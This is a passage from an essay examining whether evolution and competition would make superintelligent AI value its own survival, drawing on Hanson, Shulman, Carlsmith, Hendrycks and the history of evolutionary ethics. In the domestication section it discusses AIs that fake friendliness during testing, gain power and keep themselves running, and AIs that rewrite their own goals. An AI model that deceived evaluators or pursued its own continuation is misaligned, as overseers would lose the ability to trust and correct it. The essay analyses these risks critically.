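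Taylor also argues that goals depend on beliefs about the world. Someone who wants to protect a person's soul, and later comes to doubt that souls exist, has to revise the goal or reinterpret it. She compares steering the future to steering a boat in a current, where it is foolish either to ignore the current or to stop steering. She guesses, very roughly, that intelligence and values are nearly aligned, though she admits it is unclear exactly what she is estimating.

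This is a good reason to doubt that an AI's goal would stay the same while its understanding changed enormously, but a much weaker reason to expect the goal to become survival. The researcher Wei Dai replied to Taylor that as long as mature superintelligences can still end up with different values, it matters as much as ever which values they have.

### Hanson on adaptive successors

The economist Robin Hanson reaches a similar conclusion because he worries about human societies. The subtitle of an interview with him, *Robin Hanson on Cultural Evolution and Cultural Drift*, calls cultural evolution humanity's superpower and adds "and we broke it". Hanson says there were once hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures, and harsh conditions eliminated those with bad customs. He argues that today there are far fewer cultures, wealth and peace keep nearly all of them alive, and activists change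 them quickly for reasons that have little to do with survival. His main example of the result is falling birth rates. According to the summary of The Trajectory's *Robin Hanson*, a podcast interview about what should succeed humanity, he expects our present order to collapse unless it is radically corrected, and a more adaptive successor to replace it.

In *The End of Culture*, Hanson proposes replacing this accidental drift with deliberate steering. People would have to learn how to manage cultures, build governments that can achieve the goals they are given, and value adaptation more. He considers the change in values the hardest part, but AI may offer a way around it. In *AI Solution to Cultural Drift?*, he observes that people who would never let capitalism run their own lives seem more willing to let it run the world of AIs, where competition could produce more adaptive cultures. He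 thinks this could fail if people shield AIs from competition out of love, or force them to follow human culture out of fear. He therefore hopes to avoid aligning AI with human values, which is what most safety researchers want.

Readers of his blog objected that "adaptive" has several meanings. A culture can be adaptive because it spreads or because its members have many descendants, and an AI can be adaptive because it makes money for its owner and so gets copied. Rich market economies often have low birth rates, so a culture can succeed in one sense and fail in another. One reader also asked why people should want more adaptive AI cultures when the obvious adaptation would be to cut humans out, which would end humanity's cultural drift only by leaving humans with no role.

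Hanson's own suggestions also weaken the case for making adaptation a final goal. He admits that getting most people to care about their group's adaptive success looks hard, and says it might work nearly as well for large groups to value reaching concrete achievements sooner, such as having a million people living in space. A society that wanted such an achievement for its own sake could be highly adaptive without valuing adaptation. He has also told a reader that adaptive behaviour is required for any other goal concerning one's long-term lineage, which is a reason to value it as a means.

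Hanson's reply to people who fear any change in values is more persuasive. In *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* (2025), he reviews a book in which Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that nobody can predict what a trained AI will want once it is powerful, and that most of the things it might want would lead it to kill us. Hanson answers that the same reasoning would apply to our biological descendants, since culture and selection will change them too, yet hardly anybody concludes that we must prevent them from existing. He also doubts that all influence over AIs has to come early, and suggests there may be a long period in which people observe their behaviour and reward what they like. If so, people would have time to favour AIs that value something besides their own success.

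### What the prediction requires

The biologist George Price devised an equation that helps to show when the argument works. Let z be how much an AI cares about things other than its own success, and let w be the number of copies or successors it leaves. If successors inherit z exactly, the average value of z in the population changes in each generation by

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄

where the bars mark averages. The covariance, Cov(w, z), is negative if AIs that care about other things tend to leave fewer successors.

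Suppose half the AIs in a population care about people and the other half care only about themselves. If each selfish AI leaves 1.1 copies on average and each caring one leaves 1.0, the caring share falls from 50% to 47.6% in one generation, and keeps falling as long as the difference lasts. If the numbers are reversed, the caring share rises to 52.4%. The share doesn't change if both kinds leave the same number of copies, or if there is only one kind.

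So anyone who predicts that other goals will disappear has to show that having such a goal reduces an AI's number of successors, that there is a varied population of AIs for selection to act on, and that those who control copying don't prefer AIs with such goals.

### Whether other values cost anything

Small, steady costs add up to a great deal. If one AI's resources grow continuously at 2% a year and another's at 1.9%, perhaps because the slower AI spends the difference on making people happy, the ratio between them after t years is

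e^((0.02 − 0.019)t)

This comes to about 2.7 after 1,000 years and about 22,000 after 10,000 years. By then the slower AI would have negligible power, even though it had always spent all but a small fraction of its income on growth.

However, growth at these rates can't last 10,000 years. By then, even the slower AI would have multiplied its resources by more than 10⁸², and the observable universe contains only around 10⁸⁰ atoms. Physical limits would stop the growth while the gap between the two AIs was still much smaller.

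How much another goal slows growth also depends heavily on when resources are spent on it. Carl Shulman imagines two neighbouring civilisations colonising an empty universe. One wants to fill it with people living rich, happy lives, and the other wants only to expand as fast as possible. The benevolent civilisation can also expand at almost full speed until it reaches the most distant galaxies it will ever reach, and only then start turning its resources into good lives. Its resources therefore grow at the same 2% as its rival's.

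Unlike a purely expansionist probe, a benevolent one would have to carry its values with it, as instructions about what to do after the expansion. Shulman estimates that these might add one part in a billion to the enormous store of technical and astronomical data that a self-copying probe would need. The effect on speed could be as small as one part in a trillion. At that rate, the benevolent probes would be a hundredth of a light-year behind after the expansionist ones had travelled 10 billion light-years, which is much less than the difference a few unlucky collisions could make.

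A little geometry shows how much this matters. Suppose the civilisations start D light-years apart at the same moment, travel at constant speeds and keep whatever they reach first. If one is slower by a small fraction ε, the region it reaches first is a sphere roughly

D / ε

light-years across. With a starting distance of 10 light-years and a 1% penalty, the slower civilisation gets a sphere about 1,000 light-years across, a small part of one galaxy, and its rival surrounds it and takes everything else. With a penalty of one part in a trillion, the sphere would be 10 trillion light-years across. Because the universe is expanding, colonists can only ever reach galaxies within some billions of light-years, so in practice the two would split the accessible universe almost evenly.

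Hanson largely agreed with Shulman but noted that the strategy takes a lot of foresight and self-control. Another reader worried that a civilisation which enjoyed itself too early might weaken and be overrun by fitter aliens. Shulman's plan already accounts for this by delaying the enjoyment. Designers could build the necessary patience into a probe, though it may be hard to imagine people waiting billions of years for their reward.

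Some values can't be postponed, though. An AI that cares about the people alive today has to feed and protect them today. But this may take only a small share of the resources available to a superintelligence with access to space. Earth intercepts less than a billionth of the Sun's light, so an AI could leave the whole planet to humans and still use nearly all of the Sun's energy.

In *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025) separates labour, the values that direct it, and the things those values are about. A parent who hires a security guard doesn't need the children to be good at fighting. Similarly, an AI could protect humans without having them do any of its competitive work, so Tyler's point that humans are poor space travellers matters less than it seems.

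Carlsmith also separates two problems that people often confuse. One is an arms race, in which both sides may spend far more on weapons than either would like. Both would gain from an agreement to stop, and better technology might make such agreements easier to keep. The other is a rival that wants the waste, so an agreement would not help. Carlsmith calls such rivals "locusts", an insulting name he later regretted. They value growth and consumption for their own sake, and might burn an entire galaxy to reach the next one 1% faster. Neither a paperclip maximiser nor a benevolent civilisation would do this, because they want to use the galaxy for paperclips or for people.

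Shulman's reasoning relies on the strategy-stealing assumption, named by the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano, which is roughly that agents with good values have no built-in disadvantage because they can copy whatever strategies work for others. Carlsmith thinks this assumption may well be false in important ways. Good agents may refuse to lie or to use methods that cause great suffering. They may also have to defend fragile humans, may devote more resources to keeping their values from changing, and may take time to think while reckless rivals act.

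These disadvantages are real, but Carlsmith is careful not to overstate them. He admits that it is slightly unfair to search through every possible set of values for one that beats ours, because real competition may never produce it. There is also no single scale of competitiveness, since a shark beats a gorilla in the water but loses to it on land.

Much also depends on whether attackers or defenders have the advantage in space. A commenter put the chance that defenders have it at perhaps 80%, since whoever reaches a star first could hold it with few resources against attackers from far away. On that view, leaving locusts unchecked might reduce the future's expected value by about 20%. Others replied that the most efficient large structures might be easy targets, and that some weapon might set off a chain reaction across huge regions. Carlsmith is surprised at how confident people are about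 space warfare, and it would be odd to base a superintelligence's final goal on such guesses.

When asked about aliens, he concedes that a civilisation that had restrained itself would lose to fully grown power-maximisers or end up in an arms race with them. But he suspects life is so rare that there may be no aliens within reach.

### Selection under a singleton

Under a singleton, selection may have no population to act on. Tyler accepts that a sufficiently powerful agent could impose its own fitness function and direct development however it liked. He also expects arbitrary goals to be reasonably stable, so his argument depends heavily on competition from aliens.

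Lumpenspace calls the singleton "the real crux" but argues that an AI in control of everything would still have to repair itself, police its descendants and anticipate threats it couldn't fully model. In the discussion that followed, lumpenspace compared the singleton to Rome and the British Empire, which dominated their surroundings for a time, then stagnated and broke up into parts that competed again.

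Staying in control would certainly take intelligence, but an AI can use intelligence without valuing it for its own sake. The comparison with empires is also loose. Empires consisted of millions of people who had their own ambitions and who died and left their offices to others. A singleton could run on exact copies of one mind, and Shulman points out that computers can check redundant copies against one another, which makes mutations many orders of magnitude rarer than in living things. If each of three copies has a one-in-a-million chance of suffering a given error, and the errors are independent, the chance that at least two suffer it and outvote the third is about

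3 × (10⁻⁶)² = 3 × 10⁻¹²

A fourth and fifth copy would reduce it to about one in 10¹⁷. Copying protects the text of a goal but not its interpretation. A singleton could preserve the instruction "protect people" perfectly for a billion years and still change its mind about who counts as a person, as Taylor's argument suggests it would. Distance is another difficulty, because parts of the AI around different stars would have to make many decisions without consulting one another.

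Forrest Landry and Remmelt Ellen defend a stronger claim, which they call substrate-needs convergence. It concerns self-sufficient AI, which makes and maintains all its own parts without human help. Those parts will vary, and some variants will last longer or spread further. Selection will favour any effect that helps parts last or spread, including side effects that the AI never noticed or intended. Over time, they argue, the AI will come to serve the needs of its own hardware and change its surroundings to suit that hardware, producing conditions that differ from those that suit people. In their view, no control system could prevent this, because it could track only a small part of the AI's effects on the world.

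This is a useful reminder that selection can act on parts of an AI as well as on whole AIs, and that giving an AI a goal doesn't guarantee that all its parts will serve it. But it doesn't prove that control must fail, because the same reasoning implies that cancer should kill everyone in childhood. The human body also makes its own parts. Its trillions of cells vary, and those that divide when the body doesn't need them to can multiply faster. Bodies usually hold cancer off for decades because they repair DNA, destroy abnormal cells and limit how often cells divide.

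Landry and Ellen could answer that those defences evolved because bodies competed with other bodies, whereas a lone AI would have no such history of trial and error. They could add that cancer often overcomes the defences anyway. Both points are fair, but a superintelligence could design its defences with foresight and replace faulty parts far more thoroughly than a body can. Drift would prevail only if variation accumulated faster than the AI could correct it, and nobody has shown that this must happen.

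A singleton strong enough to stop selection would be frightening in other ways. Carlsmith compares it to the Greek god Cronus, who ate his children so that they could not overthrow him. Controlling who may create new minds, settle new stars or build weapons could lead to tyranny or permanent stagnation, and Carlsmith is unsure whether such control is possible. He still concludes that the best futures would require a good deal of it, at least to guard against locusts.

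### Natural selection or breeding

Companies and governments will be choosing which AI systems to copy long before there are rival superintelligences in space. Dan Hendrycks argued in 2023 that this process already favours selfish AIs. AI systems vary, developers base new ones on old ones, and the more successful designs spread, so Lewontin's conditions for natural selection hold. Hendrycks expects competing companies and armies to hand over more and more work to whichever AIs perform best, and he expects the winners to include systems that deceive people, gain power and keep themselves running.

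Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development can meet the minimal conditions for natural selection, but deny that this determines what it will produce. They use Godfrey-Smith's idea of a Darwinian space, in which each axis is a feature that evolving populations have to varying degrees, such as how faithfully offspring resemble their parents or how far reproductive success depends on an individual's own traits. Bacteria that compete in a flask are near the most Darwinian corner. They argue that as intelligent planners direct more of AI development, it moves further from that corner, and there is less reason to expect the selfishness typical of wild animals.

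They compare AI development to domestication, as in dog breeding. In a passage quoted by a commenter on a repost of Hanson's essay, Boudry explains that an animal is domesticated if humans control its reproduction. House cats are only partly domesticated because many choose their own mates. By this standard AI is still domesticated, since people decide which systems to develop and release, and companies rush to correct models that insult or endanger their users. In Price's equation, friendliness then covaries positively with the number of copies.

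For now, Boudry and Friederich's description seems more accurate. But breeders can only select for traits they can observe. A dog would struggle to fake good temper for years, whereas a capable AI might behave well during testing because it knows people are testing it. Selection would then favour AIs that seem friendly, whether or not they are. Customers may also knowingly choose a ruthless AI if it negotiates better on their behalf, just as some people breed aggressive dogs. And people's control over copying weakens as they let AI systems do more of the work of designing and approving their own successors.

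Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that AIs that went feral, reproducing without human supervision, could pose a grave danger. They disagree with him mostly about how close that situation is. If people can keep controlling which AIs get copied, they can go on selecting for something other than survival.

### Agents that change their own goals

An AI might also give up its original goal voluntarily. James Miller, Roman Yampolskiy and Olle Häggström argued in 2020 that an AI could have reason to rewrite its own utility function to bargain, make promises or resist blackmail.

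Suppose a rival threatens to destroy 100 paperclips unless a paperclip maximiser hands over 20. Giving in loses 20 and refusing loses 100, so the maximiser gives in, and the rival has reason to threaten it again. If the maximiser instead changes its goal so that it cares more about resisting threats than about paperclips, and the rival can see this, the threat becomes pointless. The maximiser keeps all its paperclips, so changing its goal has served the original one. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström suggest that AIs in highly competitive environments might converge on nearly the same utility function, one designed to influence other agents.

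The argument applies only where agents can at least partly inspect one another's goals and what they see affects their behaviour. It also doesn't favour survival in particular. In the example, the AI benefits from becoming stubborn, but in other situations it might benefit from becoming honest or even willing to die for a promise. An agent that will do anything to survive is a poor partner in an agreement that might require a sacrifice. A paperclip maximiser that rewrites itself would also try to keep as much of its original goal as the competition allowed.

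### Predicting a winner and recommending it

Even if all these doubts are mistaken, and selection will eventually leave only agents that value their own survival and capability, it doesn't follow that anyone should build such an agent. If a doctor predicts that bacteria will become resistant to an antibiotic, that is a reason to use the drug sparingly and develop another, not to breed resistant bacteria.

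People who largely share the forecast recommend very different things. Lumpenspace wants humanity to align itself with the growth of intelligence, and Hanson would let competition shape AI cultures. Hendrycks, who expects selection to favour selfish AIs, wants designers to counteract this through the motives they give AIs, limits on what AIs may do, and institutions that reward cooperation. Carlsmith wants to restrain the competition itself. They disagree about what is worth having and how much people can control, and accepting the forecast does not resolve either disagreement.

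The forecast also tells us little about what our descendants will be like. According to Lantz's *Tales from the Drift Wars*, Hanson's most confident prediction is that they will be adaptive to their circumstances. That is very likely true of any descendants who last, but those circumstances could reward anything from generosity to piracy.

Tyler could reply that values are worth nothing if the agents who hold them disappear, so it is better to compete than to lose nobly. This is a good argument for making an AI strong, careful and hard to blackmail, but only if the AI's strength protects something we value. If our descendants had to give up everything we care about in order to defeat the aliens, it is hard to see why we should mind which side won. And if a civilisation that cared about its members lasted a billion years before a more ruthless one overran it, its members would still have had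 a billion years of good lives.

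## Whether selection favours what is good

Pernar defined good as whatever survives natural selection, and Stewart and Vidal trusted evolution, with some human help, to lead to good outcomes. The usual reply is that selection favours what survives, whether or not it is good. Smallpox survived for thousands of years, and few people think doctors were wrong to eradicate it. Philosophers and biologists have made this reply since the nineteenth century, mostly to people who hoped to learn from evolution how to behave.

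### Spencer and Huxley

Herbert Spencer, the Victorian philosopher who coined the phrase "survival of the fittest", believed that conduct gets better as it evolves. In his 1879 book on ethics, he ranked animals by how well they fit their actions to their ends. Microscopic animals swim about at random until they bump into food or something swallows them. A cod does better, but still has to lay a million eggs for two young to reach breeding age. An elephant can find food from far off, defend itself and warn its herd. Spencer multiplied the length of a life by its breadth, meaning the amount of activity in it, because an oyster may outlive a cuttlefish while doing almost nothing. He put people in a permanently peaceful society at the top of his scale, where they achieve their own ends without obstructing anyone else's and help one another. He concluded that we call more evolved conduct "good"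 and less evolved conduct "bad".

Spencer's ideal is attractive, but its ranking of animals doesn't come from natural selection. In stable populations, a pair of cod and a pair of elephants each leave, on average, two offspring that live to breed, so the two pairs have equal evolutionary fitness.

T. H. Huxley, the biologist best known for defending Darwin in public, rejected the attempt to base ethics on evolution in his 1893 lecture "Evolution and Ethics". He agreed that our moral feelings evolved, but pointed out that our immoral feelings did too, so a murderer follows nature as much as a philanthropist does. He concluded that knowing how these feelings evolved gives us no better reason than we had before to prefer the philanthropist.

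Huxley thought the word "fittest" had misled people because it sounds like "best". If the northern hemisphere grew cold enough, the fittest plants might be lichens and microscopic algae. In the Prolegomena he added to *Evolution and Ethics* in 1894, he wrote that the weeds and gorse on the English downs had beaten their competitors but were the fittest only in the sense that they suited the conditions there.

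T. H. Huxley concluded that moral progress depends on fighting what he called the cosmic process. He thought a society should make as many people as possible fit to survive, instead of letting the strong trample the weak. He was fairly hopeful, since people who had bred sheepdogs from a relative of the wolf could probably do something to curb their own savagery.

### Moore's open question

Huxley relied on his audience's sense that ruthlessness is wrong, whereas the Cambridge philosopher G. E. Moore looked for a logical mistake in his opponents' reasoning. In *Naturalistic Ethics*, a chapter of his 1903 book *Principia Ethica*, he accuses Spencer of showing that some conduct is more evolved and then claiming to have shown that it is better. Moore writes that Darwin's theory is only about "the survival of the fittest to survive". If the Earth cooled and some much lower species outlasted us,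 the theory would explain that equally well.

Moore adds that Spencer's main view seems to be a different one, that more life is good only if it brings more pleasure than pain. But this view conflicts with valuing the quantity of life. Suppose one world has a million people with 1 unit of happiness each, and another has 100,000 people with 20 units each. The smaller population has twice as much total happiness, so someone who values happiness should prefer it, while someone who values the quantity of life should prefer the larger one. Moore complains that Spencer never made clear which he valued.

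Moore's more general argument applies to any proposed definition of goodness, such as "good means whatever selection keeps". If this definition were correct, asking whether something selection has kept is good would be as pointless as asking whether a bachelor is unmarried. But people can sensibly ask whether bedbugs are good, even though selection has kept them. Moore inferred that goodness isn't the same as survival, pleasure or any other natural property, and he called equating it with one the naturalistic fallacy.

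This open-question argument proves less than Moore thought, because two expressions can differ in meaning and still refer to the same thing. People could sensibly ask whether water was H₂O before chemists showed that it was. An advocate of survival might say that goodness has likewise turned out to be fitness. However, chemists reached their conclusion by examining samples of what everybody already called water. The equivalent test for fitness is to check whether what selection has kept matches what people call good on other grounds.

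Moore accepted that evolution might in fact have been progress. But anyone who says so must already have judged which changes were improvements, and so can't use evolution to find out what an improvement is. He also saw no reason to expect progress to continue, since the same laws would produce decline under other conditions. He thought evolutionary theory had one modest use in ethics, which was to help people work out what they can achieve and how.

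### What selection has kept

Tyler took his title from Richard Dawkins's 1995 *God's Utility Function*, which points out that cheetahs look superbly designed to kill antelopes, and antelopes look equally well designed to starve cheetahs. The survival of DNA explains both, but Dawkins warns that it "is not a recipe for happiness".

His most famous example is the digger wasp. The female stings a caterpillar in each of its nerve centres, which paralyses it without killing it, so the meat stays fresh while her larva eats it alive. Nobody knows whether the sting also dulls pain, and it is uncertain how much a caterpillar can feel. Gazelles are a clearer example. A gene that tranquillised a gazelle in a predator's jaws would spare it agony, but it would not spread, because an animal about to die won't pass it on.

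Infanticide can spread by selection too. Among the langur monkeys that the anthropologist Sarah Blaffer Hrdy studied in India, a male that takes over a group may kill the infants already in it. Their mothers then stop nursing and become fertile again sooner, so he fathers his own young earlier.

Other results of selection are merely wasteful. If every tree in a forest were short, each could get the same sunlight without growing a massive trunk. But a slightly taller tree would shade its neighbours, so selection would favour taller trees over generations, until all of them put energy into extra height and none got more light than when all were short.

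Selection doesn't even consistently favour long lives. Pacific salmon swim up a river, breed and die within days. Dawkins explains that, because the journey is so hard, fish that put everything into one attempt leave more descendants than fish that save their strength for another. Similarly, a gene for a disease of old age can persist because its carriers have usually had their children before they fall ill. Selection has often favoured an early death, which weakens the argument that an AI should preserve itself because nature favours survival.

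Dawkins calls nature indifferent, as Huxley sometimes did. The evolutionary biologist George C. Williams (1988), in *Huxley's Evolution and Ethics in Sociobiological Perspective*, considers "indifferent" far too mild. He argues that lightning and rattlesnakes can both kill people, but a rattlesnake has weapons that selection has shaped for killing. He describes natural selection as a process for "maximizing short-sighted selfishness" and condemns "the gross immorality of nature". He calls nature immoral in the same sense that pacifists call war immoral, because of what it regularly does to people, even if nobody intended it.

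Williams also sees nothing especially laudable in much of the help that animals give each other. When one animal helps another, he expects to find that the two are relatives, that the recipient is manipulating the helper, or that the helper will get something back. For instance, selection favours a female that gives a scrap of food to her daughter rather than her nephew, because the daughter shares twice as many of her genes. It favours feeding the nephew only if he would benefit more than twice as much.

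Dawkins and Williams chose grim examples, and another naturalist could fill a book with pleasant ones, such as otters at play. Their evidence doesn't establish that nature contains more bad than good. But it does count heavily against the idea that goodness is simply whatever selection keeps, because a few clear exceptions are enough to refute that. Whether nature is called "indifferent" or "immoral" matters less to someone designing an AI, because a superintelligence that pursued its own fitness would understand what it was doing to its victims, unlike a wasp, which doesn't know what its larva does to a caterpillar.

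### A lethal gene in mice

In most of these cases at least one animal benefits, such as the wasp larva that gets a meal. But the t-haplotype, the block of linked genes behind Lewontin's mouse example, can spread without making any mouse healthier or more fertile. A male with one copy of a lethal version passes it to far more than half of his offspring, but embryos with two copies die.

A simple model shows how far such a gene can spread. Let x be the share of adults that carry one copy, and let m be the share of a carrier male's embryos that inherit it from him. Carrier females pass it to half of theirs. If mice mate at random and carriers are otherwise as healthy as other mice, a sperm carries the gene with probability mx and an egg with probability x/2. The share of embryos that receive two copies and die is therefore

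mx² / 2

and the share of carriers among the survivors is

x′ = (mx + x/2 − mx²) / (1 − mx²/2)

The share stops changing when x′ equals x, which happens at

x = 1 − √(1/m − 1)

With fair inheritance, m is 0.5 and x is zero, so the gene disappears. If m is 0.95, x is about 0.77, which means that about 77% of adults carry a gene that kills about 28% of all embryos. The gene also spreads quickly. If 1% of adults carry it at the start, about 26% carry it after ten generations and about 71% after twenty.

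This agrees with a formula that D. Bruck published in 1957 to explain how lethal genes persist in wild mice. Bruck's formula gives the frequency of the gene, which is half the share of carriers, or about 0.385 in this example. Wild frequencies are considerably lower, and usually only a minority of surveyed mice are carriers. One likely reason, which Lewontin and the geneticist L. C. Dunn showed with computer simulations in 1960, is that mice breed in small groups where chance can eliminate the gene. Carriers may also be less healthy than is assumed in the model.

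Embryos that die this early presumably feel nothing, so the example shows waste rather than cruelty. But the more common the gene becomes, the more embryos it kills. If good meant whatever selection keeps, a breeder who removed the gene and saved the embryos would be removing something good.

### What competition might remove

In his 2004 essay *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom warns against inferring that evolution tends towards better things overall from the fact that it began with bacteria and eventually produced Mozart. Even if evolution has produced much that we value, it may not continue to do so. Our evolutionary history is also a sample biased towards good outcomes, because people can only look back on a history that led to people.

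Bostrom asks whether art, humour, play and other things that make life worth living would survive. Some of them may have spread because they are hard to fake. Somebody who can dance well all night must be healthy and coordinated, with energy to spare, which impresses potential mates and allies. But if future minds could prove their abilities by letting others inspect them directly, dancing would use time and energy without giving them any advantage. Minds that worked constantly and used their earnings to make more copies of themselves might then outnumber those that made time for play.

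Consciousness might disappear in a similar way. Bostrom imagines uploads, computer versions of human minds, that hand over one mental task after another to specialised programs because they are more efficient. Eventually there could be a rich, complex and technologically advanced society with nobody in it whose welfare matters.

Nobody knows whether this is possible. Perhaps any mind that can plan a difficult project has to be conscious, in which case selection would preserve consciousness for as long as it preserved planning. A civilisation might also preserve good lives with almost no competitive disadvantage, as Shulman's patient colonists would. But they would do so because somebody valued good lives and planned for them. An AI with fitness as its final goal would keep joy or terror only if it was useful for that goal.

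### Love, fairness and the critics' own standards

The case for selection is stronger than this record suggests, because selection also produced love, friendship and a sense of fairness. Huxley's dislike of the struggle for existence came from a brain that selection had shaped.

The philosopher John Dewey answered Huxley in an 1898 essay also called *Evolution and Ethics*, and questioned how far Huxley meant to set morality against evolution. Huxley had admitted in a note that morality is strictly speaking part of evolution, as the governor that limits a steam engine's speed is part of the engine. Dewey argued that people have to fit an environment that includes laws, customs and other people's expectations, where the cooperative person, not the bully, is fit. This is often true, but a ruthless slave owner may fit perfectly into a society that keeps slaves, so Dewey's argument depends on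 the society itself being good.

The theologian John Cobb (1988), in *Befriending an Amoral Nature*, argues against Williams that concern for offspring and kin is not inherently evil, and recommends extending the feeling of kinship to the whole human race. In taking a low view of kin selection, Williams also confuses the cause of a feeling with its motive. Because children carry their parents' genes, selection favoured parents who looked after them, but a father who sits up with a feverish child is thinking about the child. Williams defines selfishness by its effect on the copying of genes, so by his definition even devoted love can be selfish.

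In his *Reply to Comments*, Williams agrees with Cobb that people must make a constant effort to widen their sympathies, but he still rejects the idea that evolution is consistently good. The need for this effort supports his view, because people would not have to work so hard at sympathy for everyone if selection reliably produced it.

The defence also supports fitness as a goal less strongly than it first appears. A designer who admires what selection produced in humans has a reason to give an AI something like love or fairness, but not to give it fitness as a goal. Similarly, patients can be grateful for penicillin without caring whether the mould that produces it flourishes. Love is one of the stand-ins for fitness that Heylighen describes, and a superintelligence that pursued fitness directly would not need it.

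### Street's Darwinian dilemma

If selection shaped our moral standards, we may not be able to trust them to judge selection. In *Comments on George Williams's Essay on Morality and Nature*, Hrdy (1988) doubts that anyone can devise a broadly acceptable moral system free of our ancestors' long history as selfish and kin-selected creatures. In 2006 the philosopher Sharon Street developed a similar idea into what she called a Darwinian dilemma.

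Street argues against moral realism, the view that some things are good or bad whatever anyone's attitude to them. She argues that selection has enormously influenced what people value. Nearly everyone thinks that survival is worth having and that parents owe more to their own children than to strangers, and both attitudes would have helped our ancestors leave descendants. Darwin remarked that if humans lived like hive bees, unmarried females would think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers. Realists have to explain how selection's influence on our values is related to moral truth.

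If there is no relation, then selection has pushed people's values in directions that have nothing to do with the truth. Street compares this to setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides determine the course, so that the boat could get there only by luck.

The realist can say instead that our ancestors survived partly because they could recognise moral truths. Street thinks this is a poor scientific explanation. Parents who feel bound to feed their children tend to leave more descendants whether or not the feeling corresponds to an independent moral fact, so the fact adds nothing to the explanation. She concludes that value depends on the attitudes of creatures who value things.

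The dilemma is a problem for anyone who, like Williams, condemns nature by a supposedly impartial standard, and a bigger problem for anyone who says that survival is objectively good. Selection would probably have made us value survival whether or not it was good, so the fact that its value seems obvious is weak evidence. People who look to evolution for a goal independent of human taste face the difficulty that valuing survival is itself a human taste, and one of those that evolution explains most easily.

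In 2010 the philosopher David Enoch proposed a way for realists to explain why our values are roughly right without supposing that our ancestors perceived moral facts. If survival is at least somewhat good, then selection has pushed us towards some true beliefs about value by making us approve of what helps us survive. But Enoch has to assume that survival is somewhat good, so his argument can't be used to prove it. That assumption is also much weaker than the claim that survival is the only thing a superintelligence should want.

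The critics can more easily accept Street's own conclusion. They can say that a hunted gazelle's suffering is bad by standards that people still hold after thinking carefully about them and where they came from. Advocates of a goal that comes from the universe itself can't make the same argument for survival, because they wanted its value not to depend on anyone's attitudes.

### Evolution as evidence of what people value

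Evolution might still help an AI understand human values. *Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology*, an online essay, proposes this as an alternative to Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition. Its author worries that nobody knows whether that procedure would settle on a single answer. The essay instead defines human values as the preferences about outcomes that humans evolved to have, from a liking for flowers and warm weather to honesty and fairness. AIs that already roughly shared our goals would learn the details from evolutionary psychology, the study of how selection shaped behaviour.

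The author claims only that this describes what humans tend to approve of, so the proposal doesn't have to derive an "ought" from an "is". The author also doesn't promise a complete ranking of outcomes. Evolved intuitions clearly imply that an AI should not kill everyone, but they don't settle how much freedom people should give up for a closely knit society, so many different utility functions would be compatible with them.

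The proposal gives an AI nearly the opposite of a survival goal. The author thinks an AI should exist for the benefit of humans, as a beaver's dam exists for the benefit of beavers, and should want to preserve itself only as a means to that. If people instead let AIs evolve in a niche of their own, the author expects that the AIs would acquire survival drives and quite likely replace us.

This is a much more sensible use of evolution than making fitness the goal. An evolutionary explanation can show that a craving for sugar is a poor guide to health in a world full of cheap sweets, which an AI might not learn from watching people eat. The author admits that the field is immature and that many of its explanations are plausible but untested, but hopes that AIs could improve it.

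The harder problem is deciding which evolved preferences should count. One commenter objects that ambition, dominance and tribalism evolved too, so an AI that took its values from evolutionary psychology might become tribal. The author replies that the definition covers only what the great majority of people agree on, but favouring one's own group is extremely common. The author relies on fairness to extend concern to all of humanity, on the grounds that nearly everybody now belongs to one global society. This is reasonable, but our ancestors' sense of fairness applied mainly within their own groups, and evolution doesn't require us to apply it more widely.

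The author also recognises that AIs would have to ask what to do about preferences that now harm us, such as the taste for sugar. Evolutionary psychology doesn't really answer this, so where human preferences conflict, the author falls back on something close to Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition. Something like it is needed because a preference can be bad for fitness without being a mistake. Contraception, for example, can reduce a person's number of descendants far more than dessert does, yet most people who use it would still approve of it after learning everything about evolution.

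The essay argues that giving AIs moral consideration would be maladaptive, because people can design an AI to want only what is good for humans. On this view, it makes no difference whether an AI can really suffer. The essay raises a serious practical worry, that people might give power and rights to an AI that later harms them, and presents its conclusion as prudent advice. But many people care about suffering wherever it occurs, including in animals that cannot reciprocate. When the essay dismisses that concern as maladaptive, it is no longer using evolution as evidence of what people value, but using fitness to correct their values.

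## Whether selection rewards cooperation

If cooperation won in the long run, designers would have less reason to worry about what wasps do to caterpillars. Waser and Pernar both expected it to win. They thought an AI that valued its own fitness would treat people well, because treating them badly would eventually ruin it. This hope still has supporters. ProSocial World's *Evolving Prosocial AI, with Peter Fenton* (2025), an interview with a technology investor, recommends a Darwinian worldview as the way to make AI "prosocial rather than cancerous".

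Selection can favour cooperation through mechanisms that biologists and game theorists understand fairly well. But each mechanism works only under certain conditions, which may not hold between a superintelligence and people.

### Kin selection

In 1964 the biologist William Hamilton worked out when selection favours helping a relative. A gene that makes its carrier help will tend to spread if

rb > c

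where c is what the help costs the helper, b is what the recipient gains, and r is how closely the two are related. Costs and benefits are in numbers of offspring. For full siblings r is 1/2, and for first cousins it is 1/8. If a bird gives up one chick of its own to help its sister, the sister has to raise more than two extra chicks for the gene to gain.

For exact copies of one AI, r is 1, so the rule favours any help that adds more to the recipient's fitness than it takes from the helper's. Selection could make such copies very generous to one another, much like the cells of a body. Between an AI and a human, r is 0, so no benefit is large enough to satisfy the rule. AI inherits none of our genes, though people sometimes call it humanity's child. It does inherit much of our culture, but it could keep that culture going without us.

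### Repeated exchange

Unrelated animals and people also cooperate, often because they expect to meet again. Game theorists study this with the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. In a single round, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, so two self-interested players end up with 1 each when they could have had 3.

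Now suppose that after every round there is a chance δ of another. A strategy called Grim Trigger cooperates until the other player defects, then defects for the rest of the game. Someone who always cooperates with it can expect

3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3 / (1 − δ)

Someone who defects from the start gets 5 once and then 1 in every later round, which comes to

5 + δ / (1 − δ)

Cooperating is at least as good as defecting when

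δ ≥ (5 − 3) / (5 − 1) = 0.5

Cooperating is worth more than defecting (30 versus 14) when there is a 90% chance of another round, but less (4 versus about 5.3) when the chance is 25%.

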